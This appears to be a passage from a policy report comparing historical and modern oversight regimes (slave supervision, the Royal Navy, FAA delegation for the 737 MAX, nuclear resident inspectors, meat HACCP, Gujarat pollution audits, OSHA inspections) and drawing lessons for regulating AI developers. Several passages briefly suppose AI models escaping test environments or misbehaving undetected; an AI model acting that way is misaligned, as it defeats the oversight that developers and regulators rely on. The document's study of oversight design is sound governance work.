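Barzel could not predict which enslaved people would buy their freedom. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that it depended on the kind of work. Threats can get more out of people in jobs that mostly need effort, such as carrying ore. But in jobs that mostly need care, such as tending vines, fear and anger make the work worse, and a resentful worker can ruin something valuable. Owners therefore tended to use force and close supervision for jobs that needed effort, and rewards, including freedom, for jobs that needed care.

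Mining provides some evidence for this. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it were free. In the Chocó region of Colombia, many enslaved miners gained their freedom, which is consistent with this because they separated gold from gravel, a job that takes care more than strength.

Fenoaltea also compares how much damage a worker could do. In the American South, the livestock, buildings and other property that a careless or angry worker could spoil were worth about $200 per enslaved person, around a quarter of the average price of an enslaved person. In a Roman vineyard, planting the vines that one worker could tend cost about five times the worker's price. Fenoaltea argues that this is why closely supervised gangs worked less well on Roman estates than on American plantations.

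In Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci's model (*Slavery and Information*, 2013), owners reward and free enslaved people who do well in jobs where the worker knows much more than the owner. He finds that people in such jobs had a better chance of manumission, the release of an enslaved person by the owner, in both ancient Rome and the Atlantic world. This pattern may have other causes. Barzel quotes a historian of Barbados who noted that domestic servants and skilled tradesmen knew their owners personally and had more chances to earn the cash they needed.

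Some owners had motives besides profit. John McDonogh, a Louisiana businessman, let his enslaved workers buy their freedom by instalments. They were skilled builders, not the plantation workers they had appeared to be. He turned down $5,000 for a man whose freedom he had priced at $600, which Fenoaltea regards as closer to philanthropy than to profit-seeking.

Barzel acknowledges that practices varied so much between societies that it was hard to test an idea on data other than the data that had suggested it. He also admits that some of his examples merely fit the theory, and that he hadn't specified in advance what would refute it. He suggested that slavery was rare in northern American farming partly because workers had little to do in winter, when even indoor work suffered from poor light. Fenoaltea has since pointed out that mills in Lancashire, which is darker and further north, ran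 before dawn and after sunset without gas or electric lighting.

### Are these just-so stories?

In *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash*, the blog post whose readers discussed army commissions, Farrell (2005) points out that a clever economist can invent a useful purpose for almost any strange custom, including the navy's. Admirals took a share of the prizes their captains won, dockyard officials expected bribes for quick repairs, and captains had to buy extra gunpowder because the official allowance was so small. Farrell doubts that these practices helped Britain win. They look more like the result of bargaining among powerful people who wanted money.

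Allen replied in the comments that his paper does more than explain the navy's rules after the fact, because the same theory must also explain why privateers lacked them, why the navy didn't sell commissions as the army did, and why the rules disappeared in the 19th century. Farrell answered that he hadn't meant to call the paper a just-so story, but objected that it starts by treating the rules mainly as solutions to the Admiralty's problem. The privateer comparison is a good reply to the general charge of telling just-so stories, but it doesn't show that patronage or bribery made the navy stronger. AI laws also result from bargaining, so the fact that a government leaves a decision to developers is poor evidence that this is the best arrangement.

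McCloskey (2013), in *A Neo-Institutionalism of Measurement, Without Measurement*, accepts that Allen explains some oddities of British administration, including prize money. Her main complaint is that he never measures how large the effects were. His book links better measurement to the Industrial Revolution, but government was a small part of the economy. The gain to a country is roughly the share of the economy affected times the improvement in that share, so if government were 10% of the economy and became 20% more productive, national income would rise by only 2%. McCloskey wants to explain at least a tenfold increase in income per head. She also doubts that measurement has become easier, because it is harder in a large modern company to tell what each person has contributed.

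Her point about growth matters less for the navy case, which concerns how an employer controls its agents and needn't explain national wealth. Mokyr and Espín-Sánchez (2013), in *The Institutional Revelation*, read the book as a study of institutions for their own sake. But the missing magnitudes are a problem for anyone who wants to apply these cases to regulation, because none of them shows how much of Britain's success came from half pay, the duty to fight, or the lieutenants' logs.

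Langlois objects instead that Allen gives too much credit to falling measurement costs and too little to the growth of markets and empire. Britain's civil service grew from about 2,500 people in 1688 to 16,000 in 1760 and almost 168,000 in 1914. A bureaucracy is expensive to set up but cheap to extend, so it makes sense only when there is enough work for it. Patronage could have given way to salaried officials for this reason even if measurement had become no easier. But Langlois defends Allen against the charge of telling just-so stories, arguing that a weak explanation loses only when someone offers a better one.

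Allen (2013) replies to all of these reviewers in *In defence of the institutional revolution*. He argues that some of them misunderstand the approach he takes from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained institutions by the costs of establishing and protecting property rights. He also argues that most of their historical criticisms are mistaken. Koyama seems right that the book offers insightful hypotheses but not definitive explanations, partly because it gives rival accounts too little space.

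### What applies to AI developers

An AI regulator has several of the Admiralty's problems. It sees little of developers' work, because they use their strongest models internally. It can't reliably judge how careful a developer is from its accident record, because a careless developer can go years without an accident. And developers' researchers usually know more about their models than an inspector does, as a captain knew more about the local wind than anyone in London.

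The ship's logs may be the most useful precedent. They worked partly because the captain couldn't dismiss the people who kept them. By contrast, critics of OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors complained that the assessors could speak freely only to staff the company had approved. A regulator could require separate records from a developer's safety staff and its engineers, protect both groups from dismissal over what they write, and compare the two accounts. It could also set simple duties, as the navy did. Requiring developers to report within a day whenever a model escapes its test environment would be easier to enforce than requiring them to respond sensibly. But such a rule would also punish some reasonable decisions, as the duty to fight did.

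If a regulator sets a stricter standard for each developer that shows it can meet one, developers will hide how much they can do. A common standard, like a uniform quota, avoids this, though it will be too easy for some companies and too hard for others. Fenoaltea's argument about care, that fear may make a person clumsy, is harder to apply because a fine on a company doesn't frighten its researchers in the same way.

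The largest difference from AI regulation is that the Admiralty controlled a captain's whole career. It chose him, paid him, decided whether he got another ship and had replacements waiting on half pay. A regulator can't take OpenAI's models away and give them to a better developer. The nearest equivalent would be to withhold permission to release a model. That would seriously threaten a company that depends on new releases, but it would do little about models the company uses only internally.

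The cases also differ in who is harmed. The Crown lost when a captain avoided a battle, so it had good reason to design his contract well, but much less reason to care about the foreign merchants whose ships he seized. On plantations, the workers themselves suffered most, and owners counted this only where it cost them money. Langlois notes that residual claims work when an agent's behaviour has little effect on outsiders. AI catastrophes would harm outsiders, so the army's system of letting officers keep their gains would be a poor model for controlling them.

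## Aircraft, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses

Modern safety regulators can decide how closely to watch a company's managers, but they can't choose those managers, unlike the Admiralty, which chose its captains. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees do much of its certification work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in slaughterhouses while they operate, and since the late 1990s it has also made meat companies write and follow their own hazard plans.

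### How aircraft makers came to certify their own designs

An airliner needs three main approvals. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the factory's quality system, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the design and is safe to fly.

Since 1958 Congress has allowed the FAA to appoint private individuals, including manufacturers' employees, to do some of this work on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, on Boeing's 737 MAX, traces the current system to 2005, when the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under ODA, the FAA authorises a whole company, and a unit of its employees represents the FAA. By January 2020 Boeing had 1,399 people in this role, slightly more than the FAA had in its entire aircraft certification service.

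The argument for this system is that Boeing's engineers can assess a design with less effort than the FAA's can. They already understand the design, while engineers who move to the FAA gradually lose touch with new technology. If delegates handle routine checks, the FAA can concentrate on features that are new or dangerous. But the FAA relies largely on the manufacturer to learn which features those are.

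The FAA initially kept responsibility for 58 of the 93 detailed certification plans for the 737 MAX, then delegated more of them to Boeing as it grew comfortable with the project.

### What the FAA didn't know about the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the MAX under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. The aircraft's larger engines and their position on the wing changed how it handled in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and most pilots didn't know it existed. Faulty sensor readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

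The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. They found that some of the FAA's representatives at Boeing had known about important problems. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

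In 2013 a representative agreed that Boeing should avoid describing MCAS as a new function, because doing so might lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2016 a representative asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or the sensor gave false readings, as happened in both crashes. Boeing didn't properly address these concerns, and the representative didn't pass them on to the FAA.

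Some of this silence was legal, since Boeing had no duty to give the FAA information such as the simulator result. The representatives also had reason to keep quiet because, unlike the navy's lieutenants, they depended for their jobs on the company they were checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents said they felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

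The FAA also made poor use of what it did know. According to Courthouse News, a report by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that government flight-test staff knew about changes to the flight-control system that the engineers responsible for certification hadn't heard of. The House Transportation Committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey from 2020, 54% of staff in the FAA's certification service said it didn't delegate appropriately, and 56% said outside influence was affecting safety.

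In 2021 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is more worrying than a breach of the rules, because better enforcement of the same rules might not have prevented the crashes.

Fines gave Boeing little reason to be careful. In 2015 it settled 13 FAA investigations for $12 million and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 were more than $80 billion. A crash was a far greater financial threat, since the FAA could ground the aircraft and airlines could buy from Airbus instead. That threat didn't prevent the crashes either, perhaps because Boeing's managers believed that pilots would cope.

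More direct involvement by the FAA didn't guarantee an independent check. The Senate Commerce Committee found that while the FAA was recertifying the MAX, Boeing improperly influenced the agency's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What the 2020 law changed

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law kept delegation but tried to fix its main weaknesses. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. It must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave before it delegates certain findings on critical new features. Companies may not interfere with the representatives' work and must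 report complaints of interference.

The last of these rules took a long time to work. DOT OIG's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) reports that the FAA issued instructions in September 2022, but Boeing didn't have to track key details of each complaint until more than nine months later. Boeing had taken almost six months on average to tell the FAA about a complaint. It then began reporting complaints within seven days, but often left out information the FAA needed to judge whether Boeing had investigated properly.

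The FAA was also slow to close complaints. It had closed only 14 of the 34 that the inspector general examined, and those took an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for an average of more than 454 days. An employee who complains and hears nothing for a year has little reason to complain again. The delay also meant that the FAA couldn't use the complaints as an early warning.

### The missing bolts

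On 5 January 2024, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets. A photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed, with retaining bolts missing from three visible places.

The FAA had issued every MAX airworthiness certificate itself since November 2019. Boeing delivered the Alaska Airlines aircraft in October 2023, so a government employee must have certified it, not one of Boeing's delegates. The failure is therefore weak evidence against delegation. It is better evidence that inspecting a finished product can miss an assembly fault, especially one hidden behind the cabin wall.

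The FAA also audited the factories, but not systematically. It carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing's 737 and 787 plants and suppliers in three years, though its policy required only 54. Final assembly of the two models involves more than 6,800 processes, so 300 audits would have covered less than 5% of them if each had examined a different one. Inspectors chose what to look at, often picking areas they already knew, and the FAA kept no full list of what they had checked. Inspectors rarely came outside the first shift on weekdays, and Boeing could reschedule a task without telling them.

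Boeing itself reported about 63% of the nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance that the FAA handled in the same three years. It could avoid penalties by disclosing faults promptly and fixing them. Self-reporting gives a regulator information with little effort, but the regulator still has to judge the explanations it receives. On at least three occasions the FAA accepted "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset" as the root cause of repeated faults at a supplier. It then approved changes to the supplier's inspections that did not address the mindset.

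The first inspection of a new part was more informative. Manufacturers are supposed to check thoroughly that a new process makes parts to the approved design, but the FAA didn't require its inspectors to review the results. Of seven fuselage sections of the 787, only one had a complete first inspection, and it was the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier made 533 sections before its first such inspection. Seven sections are too few to prove that the inspections prevent errors, but reading seven reports would take a regulator far less work than searching thousands of finished parts.

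Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) found that workers in some parts of Boeing's production could inspect the quality of their own work, which the FAA acknowledged seemed to be an inherent conflict of interest.

### What the FAA has given back

Five months before the door plug failed, FAA managers had asked to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. The official who drafted the request said quality had improved steadily. But DOT OIG analysed the FAA's inspection data and found that the average number of problems per 737 had risen by nearly three since December 2020, or about 0.09 a month. The inspectors may have become better at finding problems, but the data didn't support the official's claim. The managers also didn't know that other FAA staff were still investigating complaints of pressure at Boeing. When DOT OIG asked for the criteria for returning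 the authority, the FAA said they existed but couldn't produce them.

Senior officials hadn't approved the request when the accident happened. The FAA temporarily grounded similar aircraft, gave Boeing 90 days to write a plan for improving quality, and stopped it from increasing 737 production. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) describes weekly meetings between senior officials and the company, and monthly reviews of its progress.

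The limit on production was probably the strongest incentive the FAA gave Boeing. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* puts the original cap at 38 aircraft a month. The FAA later raised it to 42, and in May 2026 Boeing's chief executive said the company had passed the review it needed to reach 47. Unlike the $12 million settlement, the cap cost Boeing revenue every month and gave it a reason to produce evidence of better quality.

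The FAA let Boeing resume issuing certificates in two steps. In September 2025 the FAA (2025) announced that Boeing and the agency would issue certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. Fortune (2025) reported the following month that FAA inspectors had kept working in Boeing's plants during a government shutdown, and that higher production wouldn't change the agency's oversight. In July 2026 the FAA (2026) said that eight months of data showed comparable findings whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. Since 20 July Boeing has issued them for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

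Having the FAA's and Boeing's inspectors work alternate weeks was a much better test than one official's impression of progress. If Boeing's inspectors had missed many faults that the FAA's normally found, the two sets of findings would have differed. But Boeing knew whose week it was and that the FAA would compare the results, so its inspectors had a reason to be unusually careful. The comparison also can't reveal faults that both groups miss, such as problems with bolts behind a cabin wall.

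Boeing's employees are certifying individual aircraft again, and the FAA says it will use the time it saves to look for problems earlier in production. The FAA still controls the pace of production and decides when Boeing may sell a new model or open a new line. In October 2026 it approved the MAX 10, the largest version. According to OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026), Boeing had expected to deliver the first one in 2023 and now expects to in 2027, with 1,555 on order. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026), in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, report that in late November a new 737 production line still had to pass an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft.

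### Inspectors who work at the plant

Nuclear regulators rely more on having their own inspectors on site. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the NRC extended a new programme of resident inspectors to every operating plant. Each of the more than 50 nuclear power sites in the United States normally has at least two. They work there full time but report to the NRC, and they can stay at one site for at most seven years so that they don't become too close to its staff.

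Federal rules give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, once the inspectors have met security and radiation requirements. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. A resident inspector can therefore walk into the control room at night or watch a repair without notice, whereas the FAA's auditors rarely came at night.

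Resident inspectors still see only a sample of the work, and specialists visit to examine areas such as fire protection. The NRC grades its inspectors' findings by their importance to safety and inspects a plant more heavily if its results get worse. A well-run plant gets less scrutiny, which gives operators a reason to perform well and frees inspectors for other plants.

Inspectors who are always on site can still miss a danger that develops slowly. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure water inside. The resident inspectors hadn't recognised the damage. Months earlier, NRC staff had considered ordering the plant to shut down for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. The operator later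 admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the lid and agreed to pay $28 million. As with the MAX, the regulator had relied on the company's account of something its own staff hadn't examined.

The inspection rules are now changing. A 2024 law required the NRC to make its oversight more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations, with final versions due within 18 months. The order covers the reactor inspection programme and calls for removing unnecessary burdens. Cutting repetitive paperwork might leave inspectors more time in the plant, but reducing their hours there would weaken the main advantage of having residents.

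### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

Electricity companies also set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that usually includes experienced staff from other companies. These visitors can compare the plant with their own, which helps them judge matters that are hard to put into a rule, such as how well a shift crew works together. INPO grades each plant and tells the company's chief executive the result, but it doesn't publish its reports. Plant staff may speak more openly because of this, though the public can't tell whether the grades are fair.

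Operators accept this partly because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them. They would also share the cost. Under federal law, if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance of about $500 million, every reactor owner may have to contribute more than $150 million per reactor. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and bases premiums partly on INPO's grades. Operators therefore have reason to watch one another, and a careless one can be penalised through higher premiums.

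Peer pressure seems to work best when the regulator can step in. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with too little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a harsh assessment of its management, and the top executives left the following year.

AI developers have some of the same reasons to watch each other, since a disaster at one company could lead to strict laws for all of them. But they don't share the costs of each other's accidents, and they compete directly. Most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing other companies how they ran a plant. An AI developer that let a rival's staff examine its training methods could lose its technical lead.

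### From carcasses to hazard plans

Congress has required the government to inspect meat plants continuously since the early 20th century. Inspectors look at, feel and smell carcasses, a method that Coglianese and Lazer say is commonly called "poke and sniff". Inspectors can find diseased animals, visible dirt and spoiled meat this way. These were once good indicators of danger, and an inspector could check for them within seconds.

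Meat contaminated with microbes can look and smell fresh. In 1993 hamburgers containing a dangerous strain of *E. coli* killed four children and made hundreds of other people ill, although the meat had passed federal inspection. Production lines were also getting faster, which left inspectors less time for each carcass. Hiring more inspectors to do the same checks wouldn't have solved the problem, because those checks didn't detect microbes.

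In 1996 the Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry companies to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a system in which each company chooses its own limits and procedures. The company lists what could go wrong at each stage and finds the points where it can control the danger. It then sets a limit for each point, monitors whether the limit is met and keeps records. A company that makes cooked sausages might decide that every batch must reach 71°C. If a batch reaches only 68°C, the company has to keep it off the market, find out why the cooker failed and prevent another failure.

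The government doesn't approve the plan in advance, but its inspectors can read the plan and all the records, watch the work, and take their own samples. They can find a company in violation if its plan is inadequate or it ships contaminated food. Since inspectors can't see microbes, they may learn more from a temperature log than from looking at the meat. But a company can falsify a log more easily than it can hide a diseased carcass, so the samples are an important check on the records.

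Two court rulings limited how much inspection the government could leave to companies and how it could act on its own test results. In 2000 an appeals court ruled that federal inspectors had to examine carcasses themselves, rather than just watch company employees do it. The department then changed its pilot programme to put inspectors back on the line. In 2001 another court considered a Texas beef processor that had repeatedly failed the government's salmonella tests. The department wanted to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant because meat can't be sold without inspection. The court ruled that the department couldn't do this on the basis of these tests, since the salmonella might have arrived with the meat the plant bought.

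### The three systems side by side

| | Aircraft | Nuclear power | Meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Designs, factory processes and finished aircraft | Equipment, repairs and how staff run the plant | Carcasses, hygiene, plan records and microbes |
| Who measures it | Company employees acting for the FAA, and FAA staff | NRC residents and specialists, and INPO teams | Government inspectors and company staff |
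| Who pays the checker | The manufacturer pays its delegates, and the government pays FAA staff | Operators pay for INPO and, through compulsory fees, for most of the NRC | Taxpayers pay for normal hours, and companies pay for overtime and their own checks |
| Who bears an accident's cost | Passengers and crew, then the manufacturer, airlines and insurers | Neighbours, the plant's owner and, up to a limit, other reactor owners | Consumers, and the company if someone traces the illness to it |
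| What the regulator can still verify itself | Flight tests, samples of factory work and visible faults in finished aircraft | Almost anything in the plant that an inspector has time to examine | Visible condition, records and laboratory samples |

Who pays an inspector seems to matter less than who controls the inspector's job. Nuclear operators fund most of the NRC's budget, but they can't choose, promote or dismiss its resident inspectors. Boeing employs the people who represent the FAA, so it can affect their careers even when the law forbids it to interfere. An AI regulator could therefore charge developers for inspections without letting them select the inspectors.

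All three regulators are better at checking physical things than at checking judgement. An NRC resident inspector can see whether a valve is open, and a meat inspector can read a thermometer. The FAA had more difficulty checking the assumption that pilots would respond to MCAS within a few seconds, and meat inspectors had more difficulty checking whether hazard plans were sound. At an AI developer, a list of who can copy a model's weights might be as easy to check as a valve. A claim that staff would notice a misbehaving model in time to stop it might be as hard to check as the assumption about pilots. A regulator should ask to see the tests behind such a claim, including those that went badly.

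A regulator of frontier AI would need far fewer resident inspectors than the NRC, which has more than 100. But they would need access to internal messages, test results and records of what the models do. An inspector can learn a lot by walking around a power station, whereas most of the relevant activity at an AI developer takes place on computers, so access to the building alone would be of little use.

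### Why failures make misleading evidence

Investigators spent years on the 737 MAX because two crashed. Nobody has examined a comparable number of internal emails from aircraft programmes that went well. The House Transportation Committee notes that it did not investigate ODA units at manufacturers other than Boeing. If 39% of delegates at a company with an excellent record also felt undue pressure, the same figure at Boeing would be a poor explanation for the crashes.

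Studying only accidents can make any system of oversight look bad. Suppose that 100 aircraft programmes rely mainly on company delegates and another 100 mainly on government engineers, and that two in each group end in a crash. Investigators will probably find delegates who kept quiet in the first group and overworked officials who missed something in the second. They might recommend moving each group towards the other system, although both have the same crash rate.

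Successes are also hard to interpret. American nuclear plants have had no accident as serious as Three Mile Island since 1979, but resident inspectors, INPO, better training and shared liability were all either already in place or introduced or strengthened in the same period, so the record can't show how much each contributed. Comparing accident rates across industries doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring either, because governments tend to watch most closely where an accident would do the most harm.

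Case studies are more reliable for showing how a check can fail than how often it does. One case is enough to establish that delegates can know about a dangerous test result and not report it, or that a government inspector can certify an aircraft with missing bolts. To measure how often inspections miss defects, the FAA could choose aircraft at random after Boeing's employees have certified them, have a separate team open the panels, and count what the first inspection missed.

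## Field experiments and statistical studies of inspection and self-regulation

In 2009 and 2010, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat took surprise second pollution readings at factories to see how much private auditors had missed. They also chose by lottery which factories would get a new kind of audit. A lottery makes the two groups of factories alike on average, so if those with the new audit later pollute less, the audit is probably the reason.

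Economists have also used lotteries to study government inspections. Where there was no lottery, they have compared firms that faced different rules for other reasons. Those comparisons are weaker evidence because the firms may also differ in ways researchers can't see.

### Auditors who depend on the factory

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to keep pollution within legal limits. Each year, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years, limited them to three years in a row at the same factory, and made false reports grounds for losing certification.

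Even so, auditors, factories and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 factories, most of them textile plants, in which about half were assigned to a reformed auditing system for two years. Under this system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how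 well their readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges rechecked factories under both systems. Under the old system, auditors had reported that 7% of readings for particulates (soot and dust from boiler chimneys) were above the limit, but the rechecks found that 59% were. Auditors tended to report readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, which show compliance without attracting attention, rather than claim that a factory was very clean. The table gives the share of particulate readings in that range.

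| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut these false reports by about 80%, though auditors still favoured the range just below the limit (see table). Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at factories in the reformed system, so the reform must have changed auditors' incentives rather than merely attracting more honest auditors.

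Factories responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator's penalties, which gave factories slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

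The experiment's main weakness is that it introduced the reforms together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. Some evidence supports accuracy pay, because the pollution auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. The fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings. The experiment lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and recheckers to start colluding.

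Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. They suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. Assessors of AI developers would probably need longer assignments too.

### When extra inspections reduce harm

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues also tested more frequent government inspections in Gujarat. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), they doubled the inspection rate for a random set of factories and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too. The factories' compliance improved only slightly, even though inspectors were more than twice as likely both to visit these factories and to cite them for violations, according to a 2014 version of the paper.

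The extra visits probably went to the wrong factories. When inspectors chose where to go, half the factories got less than one visit a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Random visits reached fewer extreme polluters, and the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties on anyone else. Using data on 10,000 interactions between factories and the regulator, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a factory about half as much as one in the other group.

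Duflo and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the regulator could choose where to send all its inspectors. In the simulation, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on a model of how factories and the regulator behave. The regulator had poor information about which factories were dirtiest, so better monitoring could have made its choices even more effective.

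From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones. Inspected employers had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in injuries runs from 2.1% to 17.7%, so the true effect could be quite small or nearly twice the estimate. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period they studied.

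The study falls slightly short of the randomized experiment its title describes. The researchers didn't have the full list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they compared inspected firms with others of similar size in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip a firm on the list. For this reason, a Department of Labor review rated the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The results may also not apply to Cal/OSHA today, since the California State Auditor (2025) found critical weaknesses in how the agency carries out inspections.

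A later study used a proper lottery and a much larger sample. Between 2001 and 2010, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used lotteries to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces. Over the year of the inspection and the next three, the workplaces OSHA chose had 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work than those it didn't choose. This was just short of statistically significant, as there would be a 7% chance of a difference at least that large if inspections had no effect.

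That 3% understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it had chosen and later inspected 24% of the others. Dividing 3% by the 56-point gap gives roughly 5% per inspection. The published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger reduction of 9%, or 2.4 serious injuries prevented per inspection over five years. This is close to the Californian result, but the 3% figure also deserves some weight because the researchers specified that test in advance.

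Targeting also mattered in the United States. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked almost as well. According to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so choosing poorly wastes much of their effort.

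Inspecting the workplaces with the worst records doesn't always prevent the most injuries. In *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, Li and Singleton (2017) compared workplaces just above and just below an injury-rate cutoff, above which OSHA was much more likely to inspect. These workplaces should be similar in other ways. An inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries or illnesses serious enough to disrupt work per 100 full-time workers. The effect was strongest in factories below the 90th percentile for injuries. In the 2019 version, Li and Singleton found less evidence of an effect in health services, perhaps because inspectors can spot an unguarded saw more easily than a nurse's habit of lifting patients without help. This method measures the effect only for workplaces near the cutoff.

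### Written plans and what inspectors do with them

California also requires employers to have a written programme for preventing injuries, a form of management-based regulation. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, studied what happened after Cal/OSHA found violations. Where inspectors cited employers for specific failures, such as not training workers or not looking for hazards, injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years, as Insurance Journal (2012) reported. But inspectors cited such failures in only about 5% of their visits. In another 20%, they cited the employer only for not having a written programme, which carried a $150 fine.

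The programme had a small overall effect on safety. The study's lead author, John Mendeloff, told Medical Xpress (2012) that the main reason was probably that inspectors often read the employer's document and looked no further.

The 20% figure may overstate the benefit of a detailed inspection. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) pointed out that inspectors often visit after an accident, and that injury rates usually fall after a bad year anyway. If some of the cited employers had just had an unusually bad year, part of their improvement would have happened without a citation.

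Several American states require factories to plan how they will reduce toxic pollution. Lori Bennear compared factories in states with and without these laws in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Factories that had to plan reduced their toxic releases more, but the difference lasted only about six years. One plausible explanation is that factories found money-saving changes when they first planned and fewer in later plans. The comparison has two weaknesses. States that pass planning laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution, and the factories reported their own figures.

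Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* reviews several studies of management-based policies and concludes that they can help, but not reliably enough to be the main way of protecting the environment. Their effect seems to depend heavily on a firm's managers. The review describes research by Robert Kagan and colleagues on pulp and paper mills in four countries, which sorted firms into five types, from "true believers" who look for improvements beyond what the law requires to "environmental laggards" who resist even their basic duties. A law that requires planning adds little to what true believers already do, and laggards can comply by writing a plan without changing how they operate.

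### Banks that estimate their own risk

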